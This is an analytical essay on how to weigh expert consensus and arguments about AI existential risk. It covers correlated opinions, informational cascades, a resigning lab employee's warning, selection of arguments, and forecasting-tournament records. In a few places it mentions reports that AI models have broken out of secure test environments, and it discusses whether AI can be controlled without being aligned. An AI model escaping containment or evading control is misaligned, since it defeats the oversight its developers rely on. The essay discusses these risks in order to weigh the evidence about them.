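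Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they heard the same lying witness or learned the same method. A very large jury is therefore only about as good as the evidence its members share. If that evidence is misleading in one case out of five, even a million jurors will get about one case in five wrong.

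People who worry about AI share a lot of evidence and many habits of thought, so it is doubtful that their judgments are independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires. The theorem also requires that each member be right more than half the time. This is doubtful too, because nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record to show that members of this group, or any other, are that accurate about what one would do. If they are usually wrong on such questions, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable.

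### Ann, Bob and Carol

A crowd can agree on the basis of almost no evidence even when everyone in it reasons sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this happens in an informational cascade. A cascade begins when it makes sense for a person to follow those who went before and ignore what she knows herself. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Ann, Bob and Carol.

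Suppose these three say in turn whether AI is dangerous. All start out undecided. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them.

1. Ann's evidence points to danger, so she says "dangerous".
2. Bob can tell from this what Ann's evidence was. If his own also points to danger, he agrees with her. If it points to safety, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says "dangerous".
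3. Carol's evidence points to safety. It cancels out Ann's, but Bob probably had evidence of danger too, so Carol should put the chance of danger at 57%. She says "dangerous".
4. Dan knows that Carol would have said this whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the position she was in, and so is everyone after him.

A thousand people could end up agreeing because of what Ann and Bob saw. With evidence of this quality, a long line of people settles on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. If people shared their evidence instead of their verdicts, a group of a hundred would almost never be wrong.

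Nobody in the example wants to fit in or fears disagreeing. The agreement is also fragile, because everyone in the line can work out how little evidence supports it, so a small piece of public news could reverse it. Belief in AI doom has survived two decades of public news about AI, some of it reassuring, which is one reason to doubt that it is purely a cascade. Another is that rationalists publish their reasons at great length. Cascades are more likely where people pass on conclusions without reasons, for instance when a newcomer hears that everyone at a party thinks timelines are short.

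### What a hundred opinions are worth

Most real groups fall somewhere between full independence and pure copying. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Each estimate is the truth plus an error, and the errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how large they typically are. Let r be the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average estimate is then

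σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If k people had unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people the group is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For a hundred people, k is 100/30.7, or about 3.3, when r = 0.3, and about 1.7 when r = 0.6. However many people join, k can't rise above 1/r. When r is 0.3, the first ten people are worth 2.7 independent ones, and the next ninety together add about half a person. Adding one outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's raises k by 1.

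Now suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability of doom, and that a single opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2. One person's warning takes her to 18%. A group worth k independent opinions multiplies her odds by 2 to the power k, so a hundred people who all give the same warning have the following effect:

| Correlation r | Independent opinions k | Odds multiplied by | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
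| 0 | 100 | More than 10³⁰ | Practically certain |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 18% |

The formula is exact if people's signals are equally correlated and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Otherwise it is a rule of thumb. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found that in some cases one can only put upper and lower limits on k. Opinions about doom don't meet the conditions, if only because two housemates in Berkeley surely share more errors with each other than with a professor in Montreal. The table is still a useful guide to how quickly the value of extra opinions shrinks.

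Nobody has measured r for this community. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects figures from other fields. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast page sales from the same five facts, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies in medicine found 0.76 to 0.79, and studies of economic modelling 0.82 to 0.96. These figures measure how closely people's judgements agree, but the formula uses the correlation between their errors. Two good thermometers give readings that are almost perfectly correlated over a year because both track the temperature, though their small errors may be unrelated.

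To measure r, someone would have to collect the community's forecasts on many questions that now have answers and check how often its members were wrong in the same direction. Even then, the result might not apply to a question about extinction.

There is indirect evidence that r is well above zero. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agree more when their information overlaps, and people who worry about AI read much the same material. The concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues also gave a lot of weight to the same five alignment researchers, so if those five are wrong, the participants will tend to be wrong together. The sceptics likewise relied on other superforecasters. If r were 0.6 in both camps, the eleven people in each would be worth about 1.6 independent opinions, so the number of people in either camp would be weak evidence that it is right.

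A reader who wants to learn more from other people's opinions should therefore look outside the group. Broomell and Budescu describe a finding by Robin Hogarth that a new adviser who makes a panel more varied can be worth more than the one with the best individual record. This is why the surveys of academic machine-learning researchers are valuable, even though many respondents have thought less about doom than the people in Berkeley.

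### Does a copied opinion count for nothing?

In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three classmates, all equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. The student should go with Beth and Chad's answer, unless she saw Chad copy from Beth, in which case each answer has only one independent supporter.

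Barnett's general rule is that an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you had already counted, which can happen even when nobody copies anyone. In another of his examples, Dawn tells male chickens from female ones by their head movements, and millions of other people do it by the way the birds strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the two answers are about equally likely to be right. Similarly, if a hundred people start from orthogonality and instrumental convergence, apply them to the same facts and conclude that AI will kill us, their agreement shows little more than that the conclusion follows from those ideas.

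Jennifer Lackey has objected that even a copied opinion can count, because Chad may have checked Beth's working before he copied it, or made sure she was good at logic. Barnett can accept this, because in either case nobody could have been certain in advance that Chad would agree. In a similar debate about experts, *When experts disagree* (2006) accepts Alvin Goldman's warning that a novice often shouldn't just count the experts on each side, but denies that his principle about non-independent opinions holds in general.

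A person's agreement is stronger evidence when it is surprising. A machine-learning researcher who thought the idea of AI doom was silly, spent a month looking for the mistake and came away worried provides more evidence than someone who grew up reading LessWrong. A committed doomer who becomes a sceptic also provides more evidence than someone who was always sceptical.

### What remains without the testimony

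Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded. If he has just announced a red Ford, you lose your reason to think one went by but gain no reason to think none did, so you should go back to whatever you thought before he spoke.

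The same applies to AI. Suppose the reader who went from 10% to 52% on the word of a hundred people finds out that all of them would have said the same thing whether or not AI was dangerous. Their testimony had a likelihood ratio of 1, so she should go back to 10%. She shouldn't drop to 1%, because what she learned about the people isn't evidence about AI. If her own reading of the arguments had already brought her to 30%, she should return to 30%. Someone who hears that the "doomers" are a cult and concludes that AI is safe is treating worthless testimony as evidence for the opposite.

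The exception is testimony that we are more likely to hear if the claim is false. Its likelihood ratio is below 1, so it is evidence against the claim. Suppose AI executives would hide a real danger because it would ruin their companies, but would talk freely about an imaginary one because it makes their products sound powerful. Their warnings would then be evidence that AI is safe. People who call doom a sales pitch would have to show something like this before counting the warnings as evidence against the danger. The evidence that doom sells is too weak to show it, and many of the warnings come from people with nothing to sell.

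Unanimity can also be suspicious when honest people would normally disagree. *Too good to be true* (2016) examines police line-ups, where witnesses often make mistakes. If many witnesses all pick the same man, something about the line-up may have pointed them to him. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased like this, the suspect is most likely to be guilty when five witnesses agree, and ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence than three. But if a biased line-up is no more likely for an innocent suspect than for a guilty one, the extra witnesses can at most cancel the evidence from the first few, leaving him as likely to be guilty as he seemed before anyone testified.

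People who worry about AI agree that the danger is serious, but their estimates vary widely, so this suspicion applies more to their agreement than to their estimates.

In a related case, weak evidence can make a claim less believable because stronger evidence would have been easy to get. If a man says he can run a mile in four minutes and his only proof is that a friend says he is fast, we may believe him less than before, because he could easily have used a stopwatch. The lack of a timed run can outweigh his friend's word. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that a perfectly rational observer can react this way. If AI companies had spent years testing for dangerous behaviour and could offer only vague worries, their staff's warnings might make the danger seem less likely. But Marks could point to models that had broken out of secure test environments, so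 the stronger kind of evidence isn't simply missing.

### How much should Coxon's warning count?

The same method applies to Jacob Coxon's resignation. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and readers can substitute their own. "High danger" means that the AI companies are on course to build something they can't control, and the reader starts by giving this a 10% probability.

Imagine two people who take jobs at AI labs. One is an effective altruist who has been convinced for years that AI could kill everyone. The other is an engineer with no opinion on the question. How likely is each to resign within three years and publicly warn of the danger?

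| | If danger is high | If danger is low | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-convinced EA member | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
| Uncommitted engineer | 1% | 0.2% | 5 |

The EA member's warning is weaker evidence because she is more likely than the engineer to give it whether or not the lab is safe. She arrives expecting to be frightened, so she may find something frightening even in a fairly safe lab. The engineer would probably need to see something alarming before giving the same warning. The EA member's warning raises the reader's estimate from 10% to 14%, and the engineer's raises it from 10% to 36%.

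Suppose a reader didn't know which of the two Coxon was and thought beforehand that he was equally likely to be either. The chance of the warning would then be 3.5% if danger is high and 2.1% if it is low. This ratio of 1.7 is well below the midpoint of the two earlier ratios because convinced people give most of the warnings, so the warning is itself a sign that he was one of them. With these numbers, Goertzel's account of Coxon's past, if it is right, would hardly affect a reader who had already allowed for this, but it would make a large difference to one who had taken Coxon for an ordinary programmer alarmed by his own work.

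Coxon's warning cost him money, since he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. This is mainly evidence that he meant what he said. It might multiply the odds by only 1.2 for a long-convinced EA member, whose sincerity was hardly in doubt, and by 1.5 for the engineer, whom people could more easily suspect of wanting attention. Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. Someone making up a scandal would be unlikely to concede that, so it supports his honesty, though he could be honest and still be wrong about AI.

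Two of Coxon's colleagues, Hubinger and Marks, then agreed with him. Their support is much stronger evidence of what people in the labs believe than of whether those beliefs are correct. All three worked at the same company and knew mostly the same models, and someone who leads alignment research would probably have been worried regardless of what Coxon posted.

Suppose each colleague's opinion would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 on its own. If Coxon was the long-convinced EA member and the three men's errors have a correlation of 0.6, their opinions are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding the two colleagues' opinions to his then multiplies the odds by only 1.16. If he was the engineer and his errors were unrelated to theirs, the colleagues' opinions are worth 1.25 independent ones and multiply the odds by 1.66.

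| Evidence so far | If Coxon was a long-convinced EA member | If he was an uncommitted engineer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| His warning | 14% | 36% |
| The cost he paid | 17% | 45% |
| His colleagues' agreement | 19% | 58% |

A reader who treated everyone as independent would have reached 31% in the first column instead of 19%.

The lost shares and the colleagues' agreement could also overlap as evidence. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* describes how one piece of evidence can screen off another, so that the second adds little once the first is known. If the lost shares matter only because they show that Coxon was sincere, and Hubinger has confirmed that people in the labs sincerely believe this, the shares add very little. Leaving them out of the first column would lower the final figure to 16%.

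On these numbers, a reader who learns that Coxon was a long-convinced effective altruist should put the probability of danger at 19%, compared with 58% if he had been an uncommitted engineer. If she thinks he would have resigned just as readily from a safe lab, his warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave her estimate at 10%. It should lower her estimate only if she thinks he was more likely to give the warning if the danger was low.

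### Independent impressions

Some rationalists and effective altruists try to stop their opinions from echoing one another by keeping two estimates. An *independent impression* is what a person would believe if she did not adjust for what other people believe. She can use their arguments, but not the fact that they hold a view. Her *all-things-considered view* also accounts for who disagrees with her and how good their judgement is. A safety researcher might say, "My own impression is 40%, but superforecasters are much less worried, so all things considered I'd say 20%."

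The EA Forum's entry *independent impression* reports that the idea was little used until about 2017, when Katja Grace applied it in several posts. Around the same time, Gregory Lewis separately distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered".

A small example shows why it matters whether people report their independent impressions or beliefs they have adjusted after hearing from others. Suppose Ann studies the arguments and arrives at 60%. Bob studies them and arrives at 20%, but he respects Ann, so he averages the two figures and says 40%. Carol also arrives at 20%, averages it with the 60% and 40% she has heard, and says 40%. Dan does the same with his own 20% and the three earlier figures, and he also gets 40%. If this goes on until a hundred people have spoken, one will have said 60% and ninety-nine will have said 40%, though all ninety-nine arrived at 20%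 on their own. If everyone had reported their independent impressions, the average would have been 20.4%.

The all-things-considered view is usually the better guide for decisions, since it uses more information. Some effective altruists make an exception for choosing research topics and careers. If everyone acted on nearly the same all-things-considered view, too many people might work on whatever the community currently thinks most likely, and too few on the alternatives.

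Reporting impressions separately reduces copying, but it doesn't make people independent. Researchers who have read the same books can make the same mistakes without ever hearing each other's estimates. Someone who has worked among worried colleagues for five years will also find it hard to say what she would think if she didn't know their opinions. The labels help only if people use them, and they often don't when they talk to the public. In the reply that Stanciuc quotes, Hubinger gave his estimate with the words "I personally think", which could mean either his own impression or his view after hearing everyone else's. Anyone who averages published p(doom) figures is probably mixing the two and counting some people's opinions several times.

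## What if the arguments people hear have been selected?

A reader can ignore what everyone in the debate believes and judge the arguments for herself. This protects her from copied opinions, but she can only judge arguments that somebody has found, written down and passed on. If far more people have looked for arguments on one side, that side may seem stronger than it is, even if everyone she reads is honest.

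### Sempere's worry

Nuño Sempere made this one of the main points of his sceptical 2023 essay. He thought a small, intelligent community had spent years producing convincing arguments about the dangers of AGI, and that no community had put as much effort into finding arguments against them.

A fellow member of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared the situation to Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of the faith. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the apologists have an answer to every common objection, and most of their opponents have never heard these answers. The apologists sincerely feel that they are winning, and the forecaster guessed that libertarians and Marxists feel the same.

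People who find AI doom absurd rarely stay to argue about it. The forecaster's examples were machine-learning engineers who find progress slow and policy experts who expect AI to be safe by default. If someone made these people explain their doubts, believers would probably have good replies. But if the doubters spent years working on their objections, their case might become much stronger.

The forecaster conceded that true beliefs can show the same pattern. Defenders of evolution built up a similar stock of answers to creationists, and they were right. When hardly anyone accepts a correct scientific theory yet, its few supporters will also have most of the best arguments. So the comparison with apologetics weakens the inference from "our side wins the arguments" to "our side is right", but it gives no reason to think AI is safe.

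### Losing people one step at a time

In a blog post, "But Have They Engaged With the Arguments?", the economist Philip Trammell described how doubters drop out. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. Those who find them weak leave, and the others stay for the next round. After a few rounds, most people who know the arguments well believe the claim, whether or not it is true.

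Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a five-step argument. Each step convinces 80% of those who hear it, and the rest stop listening. About 410 people hear the last step and 328 accept it, so 80% of the people who heard the whole argument believe it. If all 1,000 had listened to the end, the same 328 would have accepted every step, which is about 33% of the group.

The 672 people who left did so at five different points, so whenever a believer meets one of them, the believer can truthfully say that most people would reject that person's objection. Sempere had heard some enthusiasts say that newcomers each have their own reason for rejecting doom, so they can be convinced, but only one at a time. We would expect Trammell's process to produce this pattern even if the case for doom were weak.

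The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn added that a bad early step in an argument can protect the later steps from criticism, because critics give up before they reach them. An abrasive writer is also protected, since fewer people read far enough to refute him.

One LessWrong reader objected that people who stay long enough should eventually hear the weak arguments too, and lose confidence. That may happen if they keep questioning steps they have already accepted. The Forecasting Research Institute's study came closest to making doubters listen to the end, and its sceptics hardly changed their estimates. This fits Trammell's account, but the institute chose them for their scepticism, so the study can't show how a random group would react.

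### The best of a hundred arguments

A simple model shows how large the effect of unequal searching can be. Give each argument a random strength from a standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Strength here means how convincing the argument seems to a careful reader. Assume that the truth helps neither side, so both draw from the same distribution. Each side then presents the best argument it has found. The expected strength of the best of n arguments is

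E(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the share of arguments weaker than x. For 100 arguments this is about 2.5, and for 5 it is about 1.2. If people worried about doom have found 100 arguments and sceptics have found 5, the case for doom will lead by about 1.3 on average, though nothing about AI has favoured it. All 105 arguments are equally likely to be the strongest, so the chance that the strongest is an argument for doom is 100/105, or 95%.

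A reader who knows how hard each side has searched for arguments can correct for the difference. If that difference alone would make the best argument for doom seem 1.3 points stronger than the best one against, then a 3-point lead leaves 1.7 points to explain.

Now suppose the truth does help. If doom is coming, arguments for it are one point stronger on average, and if it isn't, the sceptics' arguments are. The reader starts with a 10% probability of doom and learns only that the strongest argument of all is one for doom. How much this should move her depends on how many arguments the sceptics have found:

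| Arguments for doom | Arguments against | Expected lead if the truth helps neither side | Likelihood ratio | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 27% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 69% |

Believers who are right have good reason to want capable opponents. Dutilh Novaes (2023) discusses John Stuart Mill's version of this idea, which is that beliefs become better justified when they survive serious challenges. Mill wrote that teachers and learners "go to sleep at their post" when they have no enemy to face.

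The model can also favour the sceptics. If one of only five sceptical arguments were stronger than all hundred on the other side, the reader should become much less worried, because that result is over a hundred times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't.

The numbers are only illustrative. Real arguments overlap, so a hundred essays may contain only ten different ideas, and nobody has counted the ideas on either side.

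### Proofs and experiments

No correction for selection is needed when the argument is a proof that anyone can check. Mathematicians won't find a valid proof of a false statement, however many of them look, so a proof that passes every check is equally good whether one person or a thousand searched for it.

Experimental results need some correction for selection. Suppose researchers run 20 experiments looking for a dangerous tendency that a model doesn't have, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. But if another team repeats an experiment that gave a false alarm, the chance of a second one is only 5%, no matter how many experiments the first team ran.

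A single case is enough to establish some claims. If Marks is right that models have broken out of secure test environments, such escapes are possible, even if thousands of other tests were uneventful. We would need to know about those other tests to say how often escapes happen. Much of the case for doom concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so it relies more on arguments that nobody can check against actual cases.

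### Bensinger's replies

Rob Bensinger, the MIRI staff member who answered Sempere's essay, agreed that selection happens but thought it was a minor factor. He pointed out that every widespread claim passes through some filter. People probably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but that doesn't stop anyone from judging whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. He thought that when a dispute has gone on for decades and has advocates on both sides, selection usually means a reader has to spend a few more minutes on Google, not that she must remain uncertain however strong the arguments look.

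He also argued that the number of good arguments is limited, so a tenfold difference in effort matters much less when people are looking for their thousandth argument than for their tenth. The model partly supports him, since the better-searched side's advantage shrinks, but only slowly. Its expected lead is 1.5 when it has 10 arguments to the other side's 1, 1.0 with 100 to 10, and 0.7 with 1,000 to 100.

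Bensinger thought rationalists were more inclined than apologists to look for flaws in their own arguments, and some do. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a 2026 post by someone who has thought about the problem since 2008, finds doom likely but calls the arguments on both sides bad. It says the evolutionary arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book imply the opposite of the book's conclusions.

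As for critics, Bensinger suspected that people had put more effort into arguing against the risk than for it, but that the effort was shallower, the sort people make to win an argument at the water cooler. He thought the most important filter was in machine learning, a much larger field whose members have reason to say that their own work isn't dangerous. However, many of them don't argue about extinction at all. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an EA Forum post, suggests that they don't consider it, because the case for it is harder to make to people with more conservative standards of evidence. If they rarely think about extinction, the field won't produce many good arguments about it, despite its size.

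Sempere replied that Bensinger worked in research communications at MIRI, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to say he was wrong. Bensinger pointed to a public list he had written in 2018 of reasons for being less worried. Another reader thought a single post counted for little against everything else MIRI had published.

Bensinger answered that the number of arguments an organisation publishes for a view isn't evidence of bias, because people who honestly think the danger is extreme will mostly publish their reasons for thinking so. He warned Sempere against setting a test that nobody arguing for doom could pass. A sceptic could dismiss someone who gives mostly arguments for doom as one-sided, and could say that someone who gives equally many on both sides doesn't really think doom is likely.

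Sempere said he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding anything. Medieval scholars produced many proofs of God without conspiring, and a community's arguments can be one-sided even if each member is fair. He also thought there were ways around this problem. Experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would change his mind, though weak or fuzzy arguments would do much less. He could also try the latest models himself, or rely on people he had independent reasons to trust.

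Bensinger is right that selection is a poor excuse for not reading. But Sempere was more worried about objections that nobody had stayed long enough to develop, which a few more minutes on Google won't turn up.

### Sceptical work since 2023

Well-developed objections are now much easier to find. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) sets out an alternative to viewing AI as a potential superintelligence. The two Princeton computer scientists present their view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They have kept working on the idea, and Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title describe a paper and book project in which they ask how prepared we are for catastrophic risks.

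Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents took them seriously. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe by controlling it even if they haven't aligned it. Members of the project had also held three debates with Narayanan or Kapoor, and thanked them for the effort. Narayanan and Kapoor are the kind of critics Sempere found missing in 2023, who keep debating after the first exchange of arguments.

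The essay also reached people outside the field. A law review at Jotwell praised its label as clever and important. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

Other sceptics have written about the technical arguments. *Against Doom & Pause AI*, a 2026 reading list by Gyges, collects work against the claim that doom is almost certain. It includes several years of blog posts by Beren Millidge, who thinks aligning systems like today's language models is fairly straightforward, and the blog AI Optimism, which argues that AI is easier to control than people are. Gyges also argues that only a handful of companies could build an AI that rapidly improves itself beyond human control, because modern AI needs enormous amounts of electricity and computing power. Before 2022, Gyges says, many people feared this could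 happen in somebody's basement.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Against Doom and Pause AI*, readers replied that most pessimists call doom likely rather than inevitable. One compared Gyges to someone who proves that people can build a large bridge on the first try, when the worry is that rushed teams with tight budgets will make mistakes. Another agreed that the basement story was out of date but pointed out that the race ending of *AI 2027* leads to doom without it.

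The imbalance has probably narrowed, but it is hard to say how much, because work on the dangers has grown too, as the surge in applications to MATS suggests. If the number of arguments on each side grew tenfold, from 100 for doom and 5 against to 1,000 for and 50 against, the expected lead in the model would fall from 1.3 to 1.0, but the chance that the strongest argument was for doom would stay at 95%. Large donors also pay many people to study the dangers full-time, while Gyges's list consists mostly of essays and blog posts.

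Arguments also don't help people who never read them. A participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament complained that most participants who worried about AI hadn't engaged with substantial critiques by writers such as Quintin Pope. On the other side, many of the experts Field surveyed hardly knew the vocabulary of AI safety.

Sceptical arguments go through filters too. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The two had noticed a surge of interest after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product release changed their minds. Someone who followed the news that month would have seen more sceptical arguments than usual, but they were no better than before.

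### Velikovsky and epistemic learned helplessness

Some people refuse to let clever arguments change their minds. Scott Alexander defended this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (first published in 2013). Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to mean giving up after repeated failures, and Alexander applied the term to judging arguments.

When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world. It seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for the book. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this went on for several more rounds. He then read other crackpots, whose theories seemed just as well supported but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he decided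 to believe the professors and ignore any argument against them, however good it sounded.

Refusing to update on a convincing argument can be rational. If false arguments in a field convince a reader as often as true ones do, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, and she should keep her earlier estimate. Alexander does this mainly with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He thinks most people should be more cautious than he is, because a skilled talker could argue them into anything. But he is glad that some people never learn to distrust convincing arguments, since only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

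A reader could use Alexander's method to test whether she is helpless to judge arguments about AI. She could read the best case for doom, then Narayanan and Kapoor, then the replies to each. If every piece convinces her until she reads the next one, as happened to Alexander, she shouldn't give much weight to how convincing the last one felt. This wouldn't tell her what to believe instead. Alexander could fall back on professors who agreed that Velikovsky was wrong, but AI researchers disagree widely about extinction. Alexander doesn't apply his rule to AI, since arguments have persuaded him that the danger is serious.

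### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Most readers will be somewhere between believing every good argument and ignoring them all. They can separate two probabilities that are easy to confuse: how likely doom is if an argument holds up, and how likely it is overall. The two are connected by

P(doom) = P(argument holds) × P(doom if it holds) + P(argument fails) × P(doom if it fails)

Sempere suggested that his group make this separation when forecasting, and had the impression that some of the most enthusiastic believers skipped it. This adjustment differs from taking other people's opinions into account, because even someone who had never heard anyone else's estimate would have to allow for mistakes in her own reasoning.

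An exchange below Sempere's essay shows why the allowance matters. Bensinger wrote that two essays about how hard it is to make software secure made it "quite easy" to reach extremely dire forecasts about AGI. A reader asked why the same essays didn't show that PowerPoint would kill us. Bensinger said he was also assuming that general intelligence is very powerful, that people can automate it, and that it isn't friendly by default. Another reader pointed out a further assumption, that AI's abilities will jump suddenly. Bensinger does expect such jumps, and replied that people can always find more background assumptions to list. He is right, but this is also a reason to allow for assumptions nobody has noticed.

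Suppose a reader gives each of those four assumptions an independent 90% chance of being true. The chance that all four hold is then 66%. If the argument makes doom 95% likely when all four hold, and her other evidence makes it 5% likely otherwise, her overall estimate should be 64%. If she agrees with Nate Soares that disaster could come by many other routes, she might raise that 5% to 40%, which would bring her overall estimate to 76%.

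Selection makes an argument more likely to contain a hidden mistake. The arguments that spread are the ones in which most readers can't find anything wrong, which may be because the mistake is hard to see. Sempere's example was the case for a tax on the value of land. Nobody can make more land, so the tax shouldn't discourage anyone from producing it, and many people have found no flaw in this reasoning. But somebody has to measure what the land is worth without its buildings, and the tax could cause waste if they measure it badly.

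The same formula makes very low estimates hard to defend. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that AI can't cause extinction, and would put the risk at 20% if that argument were wrong. To keep her overall estimate at 0.1%, she has to be 99.5% sure the argument is right.

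## Does the record of past forecasts show whom to trust?

Outsiders can use a group's past forecasts to check its judgement without any theory about its friendships, fears or funding. A flawed argument can last for years if nobody finds the flaw, but a forecast with a date comes true or doesn't, no matter how many people looked for reasons to believe it. However, most of the forecasts that have come due are about how fast AI would improve, not whether it will kill anyone.

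### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war and disease, along with dozens of shorter-term questions, and revised their answers in teams. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these median estimates for 2100:

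| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

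Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and they weren't a random sample of the field. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, who quotes the full report, about 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who stay for months to debate whether the world will end may be unusually open to the idea that it will.

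Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction, but this may not mean that better forecasters worry less, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, and critics say much the same about AI safety researchers.

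The very small estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among people used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of unlikely events.

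### What had happened by 2025

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four results in AI. Three are scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

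| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress could now reasonably favour the experts by something like 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios from the four results would give about 65 to 1, but the results aren't independent, because better language models largely explain all four.

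Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. So the AI experts may have done well partly because experts often expect technology in their own field to move quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

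Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone would foresee a rare event.

### How worried forecasters have done

People who already fear AI might exaggerate what it will do next. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* offers a test, covering 421 people who had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Three quarters of them thought human-level AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Half expected human-level AI by 2030.

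The forecasters' median predictions were close on two of five technical benchmarks. They predicted a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual top score was 40.7%. They overestimated the top score on a software engineering test (88%, against 80.9%) and underestimated it on a computer hacking test (62%, against 82%). They also predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

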